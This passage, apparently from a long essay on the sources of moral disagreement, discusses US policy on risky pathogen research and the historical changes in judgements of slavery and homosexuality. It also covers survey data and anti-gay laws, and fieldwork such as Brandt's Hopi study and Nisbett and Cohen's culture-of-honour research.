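Defenders argued that the experiments showed bird flu could cause a pandemic, which some experts had doubted. They also hoped that health officials would recognise dangerous changes in the virus early, while it was still in wild birds, and prepare vaccines. Critics replied that the virus might change in a way nobody had studied, and that officials could prepare vaccines without anyone making a dangerous virus. They also feared that an infected worker could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent.

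Neither team was making a weapon, so both easily passed the Convention's purpose test. That test separates defenders from attackers, but defenders can still have accidents. Governments therefore needed another rule for well-intentioned research that produces dangerous results.

### American rules up to 2026

The United States introduced its first policy on research that others might misuse in 2012. It stopped funding some experiments on flu and two other viruses in 2014, then allowed funding again in 2017, subject to special review. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that officials had suspended dozens of grants, including some for work long considered essential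 to public health.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules in July 2026. It lists seven kinds of outcome, such as making a germ more harmful or more contagious. Federal agencies cannot fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if the result could seriously damage society. They may fund a project that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome after an independent board has reviewed it. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

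Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules relied on a limited list of germs, whereas the new policy is based on what the research could lead to. The new policy resembles Article I in moving away from a list. But its test is likely results rather than purposes, so wanting to cure people is not enough to make a project acceptable. The difficult judgement is now about probability, and the boundary between a "substantial risk" and an outcome that "could potentially" occur creates new borderline cases.

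Supporters think the ban is overdue. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director says the banned work can endanger American lives. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the review of uncertain cases because no list could anticipate everything biologists will do. He also says the ban would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

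ASM (2026) objects that the definitions are too broad and the line between banned and reviewable research is unclear. Because the penalties are so heavy, scientists may avoid useful work that the rules allow. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease. Much depends on guidance that agencies must issue by mid-November 2026. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive.

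### Risk, trust and culture

The arguments over smallpox and bird flu depend much more on estimates of risk, and on trust in the people who run the laboratories, than on culture. Lipsitch and Fouchier are both scientists in rich Western countries who want to prevent pandemics. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a laboratory working on contagious bird flu for a year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that they had ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his. By his calculation, an infected worker would pass on the virus less than once in 33 billion years.

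Whether the research is beneficial depends largely on which estimate is right. If a pandemic would kill two million people, the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, then a 1 in 1,000 chance per year means that each laboratory would cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Its research would have to save more than 2,000 lives a year to be beneficial on balance. On Fouchier's estimate, even a pandemic that killed a billion people would mean an average of only about 0.03 deaths a year, and almost any medical benefit would justify the work. Fouchier's estimate is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes. But Lipsitch and Inglesby had few accidents to count, and the laboratories where they happened were not all alike.

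Better records of accidents would narrow this disagreement but not end it. An average of 2,000 deaths a year could mean 999 years with none and one year with two million, and some people think nobody should risk a year like that, whatever the average. People in Lagos or Jakarta would also share the danger from an experiment in Rotterdam without having agreed to it. These are moral objections, though Dutch people can raise them as easily as Nigerians or Indonesians.

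The dispute over smallpox seems to depend more on trust than on culture. The United States and Russia agree about little else, but both want to keep the virus. Each has a store, and neither could be sure that the other had destroyed its own. The new American policy also depends partly on trust, since it forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", even if the experiment is harmless.

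Poorer countries have their own reasons for distrust. In 2007 Indonesia withheld its bird flu samples from the WHO because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. Its health minister questioned who would get the vaccines, not whether they were beneficial.

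## Slavery and homosexuality, two judgements that changed

Many large societies practised slavery for thousands of years, but no government defends it today. Opinion on homosexuality has also changed greatly since the 1960s, though only in some countries. In both cases, people in authority often claimed to be helping those they controlled or punished.

### The claim that slavery was good for slaves

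In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow another person's reasoning but could not reason well enough for themselves, and that bodily work was the best they could do. He believed they were better off under a master, just as tame animals were under human rule.

Aristotle admitted that his theory did not fit all the slavery around him. Greek armies enslaved the people they captured, who might include men of the highest rank. He thought that master and slave had no common interest where slavery rested only on law and force. He also conceded that one can't reliably recognise a natural slave by his body. He reports that some of his contemporaries went further and held that slavery exists only by law, is contrary to nature and is therefore unjust.

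On 6 February 1837, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the United States Senate that slavery was "a positive good" for both races. In his *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, he claimed that black Africans had never before reached so civilised a condition. He asked senators to compare an old, sick slave, surrounded by family and looked after by a kind master, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. Even if his picture of the slave had been accurate, the comparison was a convenient one, because a slave who wanted to know whether slavery benefited him would have compared it with freedom.

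Earlier American politicians had more often excused slavery as a necessary evil. The introduction to Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good* links the new defence to abolitionists' growing attacks and to the fear that followed Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion in Virginia. The number of slaves in the country had also grown, from about 700,000 in 1790 to more than two million by 1830.

Enslaved people had been contradicting such claims for decades. In 1774 a group of them told the governor of Massachusetts that they had a natural right to freedom, like all other men. Mary Prince, who was born into slavery in Bermuda, published her life story in London in 1831. She wrote that anyone who thought slaves were happy and did not want to be free was either ignorant or lying, and added, "I never heard a slave say so." Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, explained why slaves who were asked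 about their masters almost always said they were content. A slave on a large plantation had once complained to a man on the road without realising that the man was his owner, who later sold him to a trader from Georgia.

### Why slavery ended

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies from 1834. It paid the owners £20 million and made most of the former slaves keep working for them as "apprentices" until 1838. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021, though those who profit from it usually hide it. After the armed group Islamic State began enslaving Yazidi women in August 2014, more than 120 Muslim scholars wrote in an open letter that Islam forbids bringing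 slavery back.

Abolitionists had good arguments, but so did the critics of slavery whom Aristotle mentions, and slavery outlasted them by more than two thousand years. Argument alone can't explain why abolition came when it did. Arguments may have had more effect once campaigners could reach a large public. From the late 1780s, British abolitionists sold cheap pamphlets, promoted the autobiography of the former slave Olaudah Equiano and collected petitions from hundreds of towns.

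Economic interest explains who defended slavery much better than why slavery ended. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery after its sugar colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and the colonies still valuable when Parliament acted in 1807. In 1860 the price of an American slave was close to its peak, so American slaveholders were not losing money either.

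Slaves also fought for their freedom. In the French colony that became Haiti, they rose in 1791, won emancipation within three years, and defeated the army that Napoleon sent to regain control. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 slaves joined an uprising at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed its abolition law less than two years later. But Nat Turner's rebellion, also in 1831, led Virginia to tighten its slave laws. Virginia may have reacted differently because white Virginians feared for their own lives, while British voters lived an ocean away from the revolt and could ask whether the colonies were worth the trouble.

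In *The Honor Code*, Kwame Anthony Appiah (2010) offers an explanation based on honour, by which he means a right to respect. He observes that the arguments against slavery were familiar long before most people acted on them. In his account, British people came to feel that slavery disgraced their country, and British workers also resented the insult of a system that treated manual labour as fit only for slaves. This helps explain why so many people who had never met a slave signed petitions against slavery.

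Honour can also motivate people to defend slavery, as when Calhoun told the Senate that he was defending "the honor and interests" of the people he represented. Shame about slavery only helps abolition if people already suspect that slavery is wrong, so Appiah's account also needs the moral arguments against it. The account also fits some countries better than others. Haiti's slaves freed themselves by force, and the United States abolished slavery after a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Many white Southerners accepted the new law long before they changed their minds, if they ever did.

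### From crime to illness

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, proposed a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made slaves run away. He recommended whipping to prevent it. Few doctors outside the South took this seriously, but it shows how a diagnosis can turn a person's objection into a symptom. In the twentieth century, psychiatrists did something similar, and much more successfully, to gay men and lesbians.

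Sex between men carried the death penalty in England until 1861 and remained a crime until 1967. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency with another man. He avoided prison by accepting a year of hormone treatment to suppress his sex drive. Also in 1952, the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual.

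If homosexuality is an illness, curing it benefits the patient, as setting a broken arm does. Some doctors tried years of psychoanalysis, and others gave men electric shocks, or drugs that made them vomit, while showing them pictures of other men. In 2004 Glenn Smith and colleagues published interviews with 29 people who had received such treatments in Britain, and concluded that the treatments had done lasting damage. The participants had volunteered to be interviewed, so they may not have been typical. However, the doctors had no good evidence that the treatments worked.

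The case for calling homosexuality an illness rested partly on a mistake about non-moral facts. Psychiatrists had mostly studied gay patients and prisoners, who were likely to be troubled. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported on 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none in treatment. She showed experts the men's answers to standard personality tests. The experts could not tell which men were gay, and they rated the two groups as equally well adjusted.

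Her results alone did not settle the matter. From 1970, activists disrupted the association's meetings, and in 1972 a gay psychiatrist addressed one in a mask and a wig because he feared for his career. The association's trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, had proposed that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function. Opponents forced a vote of the whole membership in 1974, and 58% supported the trustees. In 1990, the World Health Organization's member states approved a new classification of diseases that no longer listed homosexuality.

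Critics complained that psychiatrists had decided a scientific question by voting. Hooker's finding was scientific, and no vote could have changed it. But whether an unusual desire is a disorder also depends on which conditions we count as bad, which involves a value judgement. Distress doesn't prove that a desire is a disorder. A gay man in 1960 who risked losing his family and job might well have had an easier life if he had been heterosexual, just as a girl may fare better if she isn't the only uncut one in her village. But that is at least as much a reason to change how other people treat him as to change him.

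### What changed between 2013 and 2025

In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 5% of adults in Germany and Sweden called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. Pew's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) gives answers to the same question from 2013, or early 2014 in India. Among the 22 countries surveyed both times, the share who object fell by at least five percentage points in ten and rose by that much only in Nigeria.

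The table shows some of the changes, with 2025 figures from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026).

| Country | Unacceptable, 2013 → 2025 | Acceptable, 2013 → 2025 | Not a moral issue, 2013 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 40% → 24% | 36% → 37% | 15% → 36% |
| South Africa | 62% → 49% | 18% → 22% | 12% → 24% |
| Brazil | 39% → 28% | 44% → 42% | 14% → 27% |
| Japan | 31% → 21% | 38% → 46% | 25% → 31% |
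| Kenya | 88% → 80% | 3% → 3% | 9% → 16% |
| India | 67% → 59% | 9% → 9% | 11% → 14% |
| United States | 37% → 39% | 23% → 23% | 35% → 37% |
| Nigeria | 85% → 96% | 1% → 1% | 11% → 3% |

In Mexico, Brazil and Kenya, fewer people condemned homosexuality, but the share who called it acceptable hardly rose. Instead, more people said it wasn't a moral issue. Views on slavery changed differently, because people did not stop seeing it as a moral issue. Falling disapproval of homosexuality therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people believe same-sex relationships are good for people.

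Survey answers in Nigeria moved in the opposite direction, and the share of people who said homosexuality was not a moral issue fell by more than half. In January 2014, between the two surveys, the country introduced prison sentences of up to 14 years for entering a same-sex marriage. The law may have hardened opinion or made people more careful about what they told interviewers.

Age differences in opinion are a poor guide to how opinion will change. In *Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Vary Widely Across Globe*, Wike (2016) reports that 79% of South Koreans aged 50 or over rejected homosexuality in 2013, compared with 28% of those under 30. Yet overall disapproval was 57% in 2013 and 56% in 2025, even though older people had died and younger ones had reached adulthood in between. Opinion there had changed quickly before 2013. Pew Research Center (2014) reports that the share of South Koreans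 who thought society should accept homosexuality rose from 18% in 2007 to 39% in 2013. On the same question, acceptance fell over those six years from 83% to 77% in France and from 14% to 9% in Turkey.

Over a longer period, most countries have become more accepting of homosexuality. In *Public Attitudes about Homosexuality and Gay Rights across Time and Countries*, Smith, Son and Kim (2014) estimate that acceptance grew by an average of 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points a year, depending on the survey. In the survey with the most favourable results, 90% of countries had become more accepting over about two decades.

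### Laws moving in both directions

Singapore repealed its ban on sex between men in 2022, and courts struck down similar bans in Mauritius in 2023 and Saint Lucia in 2025. Thailand began registering same-sex marriages in January 2025. In November 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled that member states must recognise same-sex marriages performed in other member states.

Other governments have introduced new penalties or increased old ones. In March 2026, Senegal's parliament voted 135 to none, with three abstentions, to raise the prison sentence for homosexual acts from between one and five years to between five and ten (Associated Press, *Senegal lawmakers approve new bill toughening punishment for homosexual acts*, 2026). In June, the parliament voted unanimously for a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, but the Constitutional Council struck it down (Manoël-Florisse, *Senegal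 Court blocks constitutional ban on same-sex marriage*, 2026).

Niger adopted its own law in June, with sentences of up to 20 years (Stewart, 2026, *Niger adopts anti-LGBTQ law, threatens up to 20 years in prison*). This brought the number of countries that criminalise homosexuality to 66, by the count in Stewart's *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations* (2026). Gabon made same-sex relations a crime in 2019 and repealed the law a year later, but Stewart's *Prediction* (2026) reports that political observers there expect the ban to return.

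Religion is part of the explanation. *Muslim nations add anti-gay laws as Christian nations repeal them* (Stewart, 2026) reports that 36 of the 66 countries have Muslim majorities. But the division is less neat than that title suggests. Uganda and Ghana are both mostly Christian, yet Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023, and AllAfrica's *Senegal Lawmakers Back Tougher Anti-LGBTQ+ Law* mentions a proposed law in Ghana.

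Supporters of Senegal's law say they are defending their culture. AllAfrica's *Senegalese MPs Vote to Double Jail Terms for Same-Sex Relations* quotes the culture minister calling "LGBT philosophy" foreign to Senegalese customs. Critics of such laws point out that many former British colonies inherited their bans from British rulers, who had written one into India's penal code in 1860. Neither argument settles whether the laws are good, because an idea can be correct even if it is foreign or colonial in origin.

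### Is the change progress?

A moral realist can say that defenders of slavery were mistaken and that later generations corrected the mistake. This kind of explanation is most convincing where the old judgement rested on false factual claims. Aristotle thought some people could not direct their own lives, and Calhoun thought slaves were well looked after and better off for being enslaved. Psychiatrists thought gay people were generally unwell. Anyone who held one of these beliefs and learned it was false would have had a reason to change sides without adopting new values.

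But such corrections would not refute the whole defence. Calhoun also argued that slavery spared the South from conflict between workers and employers, and so made free government there more stable. A listener could learn how miserable slaves were and still think that other people's stability justified their misery. The realist has to call that a moral mistake, and needs a reason for doing so beyond the fact that most people now agree.

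On a relativist reading, one set of standards replaced another, and history seems to have moved towards our standards because we judge slavery by them. A relativist can still call a change an improvement if it brings a society closer to standards it already holds. Americans who had declared that all men are created equal had a reason of their own to free their slaves. But societies can adjust their standards to protect a practice. When Virginia's leaders declared in 1776 that all men are by nature free, they added the words "when they enter into a state of society", so that slaveholders could say the principle did not cover slaves. If right and wrong depended on what most free Virginians accepted, a Virginian who condemned slavery on principle would have been mistaken until enough of his neighbours agreed with him, which many people find hard to believe.

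We can't tell from the direction of change which reading is correct. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Someone who assumed the latest opinion was the best would have had to accept slavery in 1802 and reject it again in 1848.

In May 2026, Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider a behaviour morally acceptable had fallen by six to nine percentage points in a year for five of the 20 behaviours it tracks: birth control (now 83%), having a baby outside marriage (58%), gambling (57%), sex between teenagers (35%) and cloning animals (27%). Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations was 62%, up from 40% in 2001 but down from a peak of 71% in 2022.

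Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals is also at its lowest level so far, and many of the people who object to those consider themselves progressive, so the change is not simply a return to traditional morality. The changes also differed by party affiliation, with acceptance of divorce falling by 14 points among independents and rising by 12 among Republicans. Changes this large within a single year and a part of the sample may be partly chance. Acceptance of most of the behaviours is still higher than it was 25 years ago, but the long rise has mostly stopped or reversed.

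Americans' own sense of whether morals are improving is not much help, because it can shift faster than the nation's morals are likely to. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 80% of Americans said in 2026 that the country's moral values were getting worse. Among Republicans, the share was 97% in 2023, under a Democratic president. It fell to 39% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, and rose to 67% in 2026.

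### Hearing the people affected

A more useful test is how a change came about. Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, argues from the history of British abolition that powerful people tend to mistake what suits them for what is right, and that challenges from the people they dominate can correct this bias. We can therefore ask whether a judgement's supporters still hold it after hearing from everyone it affects, in conditions where those people can speak safely. We don't have to decide beforehand which judgement is correct.

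The defence of slavery does badly on this test. Calhoun wanted the Senate to refuse even to receive petitions against slavery, because he feared that debate would make the "most unquestionable right" doubtful. On the day he spoke, according to Teaching American History, the former president John Quincy Adams raised in the House of Representatives a petition that supposedly came from slaves. Other members tried to censure him. The petition turned out to support slavery and was presumably forged to embarrass him. Within a week the House had resolved that slaves had no right to petition. Several Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Defenders of slavery would have had little need for such rules if they had been confident that slaves would confirm Calhoun's account.

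Safe conditions matter because people's testimony can mislead when they don't feel free to speak. In the 1930s the American government paid writers to interview more than 2,000 former slaves, some of whom said life had been better under slavery. Most of the interviewers were white, and many of the former slaves were very old, desperately poor and dependent on white officials for help. Historians have found that former slaves tended to speak more critically of slavery to black interviewers.

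The removal of homosexuality from the psychiatric manual does better, because it followed several years in which gay people told psychiatrists what the diagnosis had done to them. But those affected don't all agree. In 2003 Spitzer, who had drafted the change, published a study based on interviews with 200 people who said therapy had made them less homosexual. Religious groups cited it as evidence that such therapy works. He apologised for the study in 2012, saying he had been unable to tell whether the reports were true. People who say a therapy helped them should be heard, but their reports should be considered alongside evidence about whether it usually helps.

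Senegal's new law can't pass the test at present. AllAfrica reports that anyone who promotes or finances same-sex relationships now risks three to seven years in prison, so gay people and their friends can hardly make their case. In 2013, 26% of Senegalese told Pew that homosexuality was not a moral issue, yet no member of parliament voted against the law. Even so, most Senegalese might well keep the law after a free debate.

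Hearing people out also doesn't oblige anyone to agree with them. Laws against burglary affect burglars, but listening to burglars gives us no reason to repeal those laws. A devout mother might listen to her gay son for years, believe everything he tells her about his life with another man, and still think that God forbids it, though she would find it harder to claim that he would be happier alone.

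## Where the disagreements come from

Two people who disagree about whether an act is beneficial may have different beliefs about the facts or about who is affected. They may share values but rank them differently. They may also disagree about who has the right to decide, whether a word such as "gambling" covers the act, or whether the act is a moral matter at all.

The table shows how each source of disagreement appears in the cases. Slavery and homosexuality have separate rows because people disagreed about them for different reasons. A dash means the source contributes little in that case.

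| Case | Non-moral facts | Who counts as affected | Ranking of shared values | Who may decide | Where a word stops applying | Whether it is a moral matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | whether bad news harms patients | — | longer life or less suffering | patient, family or doctor | when a teenager is "mature" | — |
| Genital cutting | how much harm the milder forms do | whether men's wishes count | an intact body or a place in a tradition | parents or the grown child | whether a prick is "mutilation" | whether circumcising boys is just a custom |
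| Free media | whether bans prevent violence | believers who never see the film | free speech or respect for religion | national or international judges | what "defiles" a name | — |
| Gambling | how many people lose heavily | gamblers' partners and children | freedom or protection from ruin | adults or the state | insurance, day trading, prediction markets | half of Americans say it isn't |
| Biological weapons and research | how likely an accident is | people abroad who share the danger | fewer deaths on average or no catastrophic year | two states or all of them | what counts as "protective" | — |
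| Slavery | whether slaves were content | whether slaves' interests count equally | social order or freedom | — | whether "all men" includes slaves | — |
| Homosexuality | whether gay people are unwell | — | obedience to God or happiness | the couple or the state | what counts as a "disorder" | more people now say it isn't |

### Six sources of disagreement

The dispute over bird flu research is the clearest example of disagreement about non-moral facts, because Fouchier and Lipsitch differ mainly in their estimates of the risk. Facts matter much less in the dispute over Holocaust denial, since German and American legislators agree that the genocide happened.

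Religious beliefs are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some apparent moral disagreements may be about religious questions, such as whether there is a soul. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may share her doctor's values, but a disagreement about what God has commanded can last as long as one about values.

Slavery is the best example of a dispute about whose interests count. Calhoun's argument that it kept the South stable can justify slavery only to someone who gives the slaves' lives very little weight. Relatives who argue about whether to tell a father he has cancer don't disagree about this, because they are all thinking mainly of him.

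The disputes over free media best show how people can share values but rank them differently. Greeks and Singaporeans mostly agree that an uncensored press matters, but disagree about how much. The judges who let Austria seize the Innsbruck film also valued free expression, but they gave religious peace more weight. Fouchier and Lipsitch, by contrast, don't obviously disagree about priorities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong sees a broader difference in how moralities rank values, with some emphasising family and community and others individual rights. This fits the many elderly Korean Americans who prefer to let the family decide about life support. It fits Chinese cancer patients less well, since most of them want to know their diagnosis.

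In medicine, too, much can depend on who has the right to decide. Georgette Malette won her case because the decision to accept or refuse a blood transfusion was hers, whether or not it did her good. But in the dispute over slavery, giving the decision to someone else would not have satisfied abolitionists, who thought nobody had the right to enslave anyone.

Arguments about what a word covers are most common in debates about gambling. A regulator and a trader can agree about when a contract on an election pays out and still disagree about whether buying one is gambling. Governments also disagree about whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox, but that disagreement isn't about a word, because they know what is in the two official stores.

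A dispute about a word can also hide a dispute about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses courage as an example. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of something good, warriors and pacifists both admire it but find it in different acts. If it means facing death in battle, they can agree about which acts are courageous but disagree about whether to admire them. Similarly, people could agree to use "mutilation" only for cutting that removes tissue and still disagree about whether to allow a prick, which removes none.

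Gambling is also the clearest case of disagreement about whether something is a moral matter. An Indonesian who cites a religious prohibition and an American who sees betting as a way to spend an evening may have trouble starting an argument, because only one of them thinks there is a moral question to argue about. In the dispute over biological weapons, everyone agrees that starting an epidemic is a moral matter.

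### The main source in each case

A rough way to find the main source of a disagreement is to imagine settling one question and estimate how many people would change their minds. Nobody has measured this for the six cases, so the answers are judgements.

Disagreements in medicine are mainly about who may decide. If everyone accepted that the choice belonged to the patient, and doctors asked early enough what she wanted to know, most disputes about disclosure would end. Assisted dying is different, because many opponents would object even if the request was plainly the patient's own.

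Consent matters most in the disagreement over circumcising boys. An objection based on consent doesn't apply to a man of 25 who chooses the operation for himself. With girls, beliefs about health seem to matter more, at least for parents like Adama Baldeh, the Gambian father who changed his mind. But health would not settle the question for people who think their religion requires the practice.

People disagree about free media mainly because they rank free expression differently against respect for religion or for the memory of a genocide. Disagreements about biological research are mainly about the facts of how risky it is, although governments that distrust each other may never agree on those facts.

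The largest differences between countries over gambling come from whether people regard it as a moral matter. People who see nothing wrong with betting itself more often argue about how many gamblers lose heavily and whether the state should protect them.

People disagreed about slavery mainly because they disagreed about whose interests counted. Better information about slaves' lives would have changed some minds, but slaveholders already knew a great deal about those lives. In Mexico and Brazil, much of the recent change in attitudes toward homosexuality happened because more people came to think it isn't a moral matter, but this doesn't explain the change in Nigeria.

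### Hopi children and their birds

These judgements depend on guesses about what people would think if they agreed on the facts, and philosophers have tried to find evidence about this. *Ethical Relativism* calls a disagreement "fundamental" if it would remain even when both sides agreed perfectly about the properties of the thing they were judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a more demanding idea, radical disagreement, which would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for, with both sides informed, unbiased and reasoning well.

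The philosopher Richard Boyd, a moral realist, claimed in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral ones. Testing this requires knowing what people believe as well as what they condemn, and ethnographies often don't record enough of their beliefs. For that reason, Richard Brandt had already done his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people in the Southwest, and published it as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

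Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes one of the people Brandt interviewed: "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Many white Americans would have objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds felt no pain or that suffering animals were rewarded in an afterlife, but he found that the Hopi believed neither. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

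This is a better test than a list of strange customs because Brandt checked the most obvious factual explanations, but he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The remark that nobody objected came from one person speaking for a whole community, and communities often contain more dissent than a visitor hears about. The difference may also be narrower than it looks. An American shocked by the birds might still fish for sport, so the two groups may have disagreed about which animals' suffering matters, or what excuses it, rather than whether animals matter at all.

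Another philosopher, John Ladd, published fieldwork with the Navaho in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* calls his conclusions about the difficulties disagreement poses somewhat more optimistic than Brandt's, though perhaps not radically different.

Michele Moody-Adams raised a deeper objection in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), which Feleppa (2000, *Book Review*) describes as an attempt to establish a plausible idea of moral objectivity. She argued that actions and words get their meaning from the culture around them. An American who hears about the birds may imagine a child tormenting an animal, while a Hopi parent may see a familiar game with a pet. If they aren't judging the same act, their different verdicts don't show that they disagree about values. She thought this created an "insuperable" difficulty for anyone trying to prove that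 a disagreement between cultures can't be resolved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral psychology, by John Doris, Stephen Stich and two colleagues, gives two replies. The first is that careful observation and interviews can tell us a good deal about what people mean. The second is that if they can't, nobody could use such evidence to show that cultures agree either. Curry and colleagues' finding that people everywhere approve of respecting property would then be as doubtful as Brandt's finding about the birds.

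The second reply doesn't rescue Brandt, since it would leave us with no evidence for either view. The first is more persuasive, but how persuasive depends on the study. An interviewer can fairly easily explain to people in Los Angeles what it means for a doctor to tell a patient she has cancer, especially if they share a background and language. An outsider has a harder time knowing what a game means to the people who grew up playing it.

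### Insults in the American South

The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied groups who have much more in common than the Hopi and white Americans do. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), they tried to explain why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North.

Their explanation begins with herding. A thief can drive away a herd but not a field, so where the state is too weak to stop theft, a herder benefits from a reputation for hitting back. He can't let an insult pass, because it suggests he is easy to rob. Many of the South's early white settlers came from herding areas of Britain. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the settlers' ideas about honour survived long after most of their descendants had stopped herding and could rely on the police.

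Nisbett and Cohen tested this explanation against homicide records and surveys. White men in the South were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that began with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in those that happened during a robbery or other serious crime. In surveys, white southerners were more likely to say that violence was "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man".

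In one experiment, the researchers wrote to hundreds of employers around the country as a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan looking for a job. In some letters he admitted to a manslaughter conviction. He had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In the other letters he admitted to stealing a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were more helpful and sympathetic than northern ones towards the man who had killed someone, but not towards the thief, so they weren't simply more forgiving of criminals. One southern employer told the man convicted of manslaughter that anyone could have been in his situation and invited him to visit, and no northern employer was as sympathetic.

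In one experiment, white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples, supposedly for a study of blood sugar. As some of them walked down a narrow corridor, an actor bumped into them and swore at them. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose about twice as much in the insulted southerners as in southerners who weren't insulted. Among northerners, the insult caused no extra rise. Testosterone also rose much more in the insulted southerners.

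The hormone levels show that southerners found the insult more upsetting, but a person can be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The surveys and letters are better evidence about moral judgement.

### Would the difference survive agreement on the facts?

In 2008 Doris and the philosopher Alexandra Plakias used this research against the claim that well-informed, reasonable people would come to agree on most moral questions. They argued that the usual ways of explaining away a disagreement fail here. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree that the man in the bar had insulted the applicant. Self-interest is a poor explanation, since southerners gain no obvious advantage from excusing a stranger in Michigan. Nobody has shown that southerners reason worse than northerners. Living conditions don't explain the difference either, since both groups now have police and few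 people in either group keep herds.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim about facts, because the research did not test whether the two groups shared all the relevant beliefs. They might agree that a remark was an insult but disagree about what happens to a man who ignores one. If southerners think he will be attacked again, and northerners think the matter will end there, they disagree about a non-moral fact. Nisbett and Cohen's explanation makes this plausible, because they think the code of honour began as a way to deter thieves. Researchers could ask people about this belief, then check whether the moral difference disappears among those who give the same answer.

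Doris and his co-authors accept that southerners might change their minds if they fully appreciated how much violence the honour code causes. But they add that southerners might instead decide that honour is worth the violence, and that anyone who expects them to change their minds has to give a reason. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether southerners would change their minds.

Other critics doubt that the two groups disagree about what is permissible. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes the suggestion that southerners may just be more willing to forgive a violent act. An employer can offer a job to a man who killed someone and still think the man should have walked away. The survey answers about justified violence are harder to explain this way.

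Two of these critics, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, prefer a different example. Hauser and Linda Abarbanell (2010) found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge a harmful action to be worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Mayan people in a nearby town and Western internet users did, so the difference was not simply between Mayan and Western culture. The finding also bears on the debate over whether letting a patient die differs morally from giving a lethal injection.

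Doris and Plakias also reported an unpublished study that did ask about facts. American students of European descent and Chinese students read about a town where a murder was about to set off ethnic riots. The authorities did not know who the killer was, but prevented the riots by framing an innocent man. The American students tended to think this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to think it was right, and held the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

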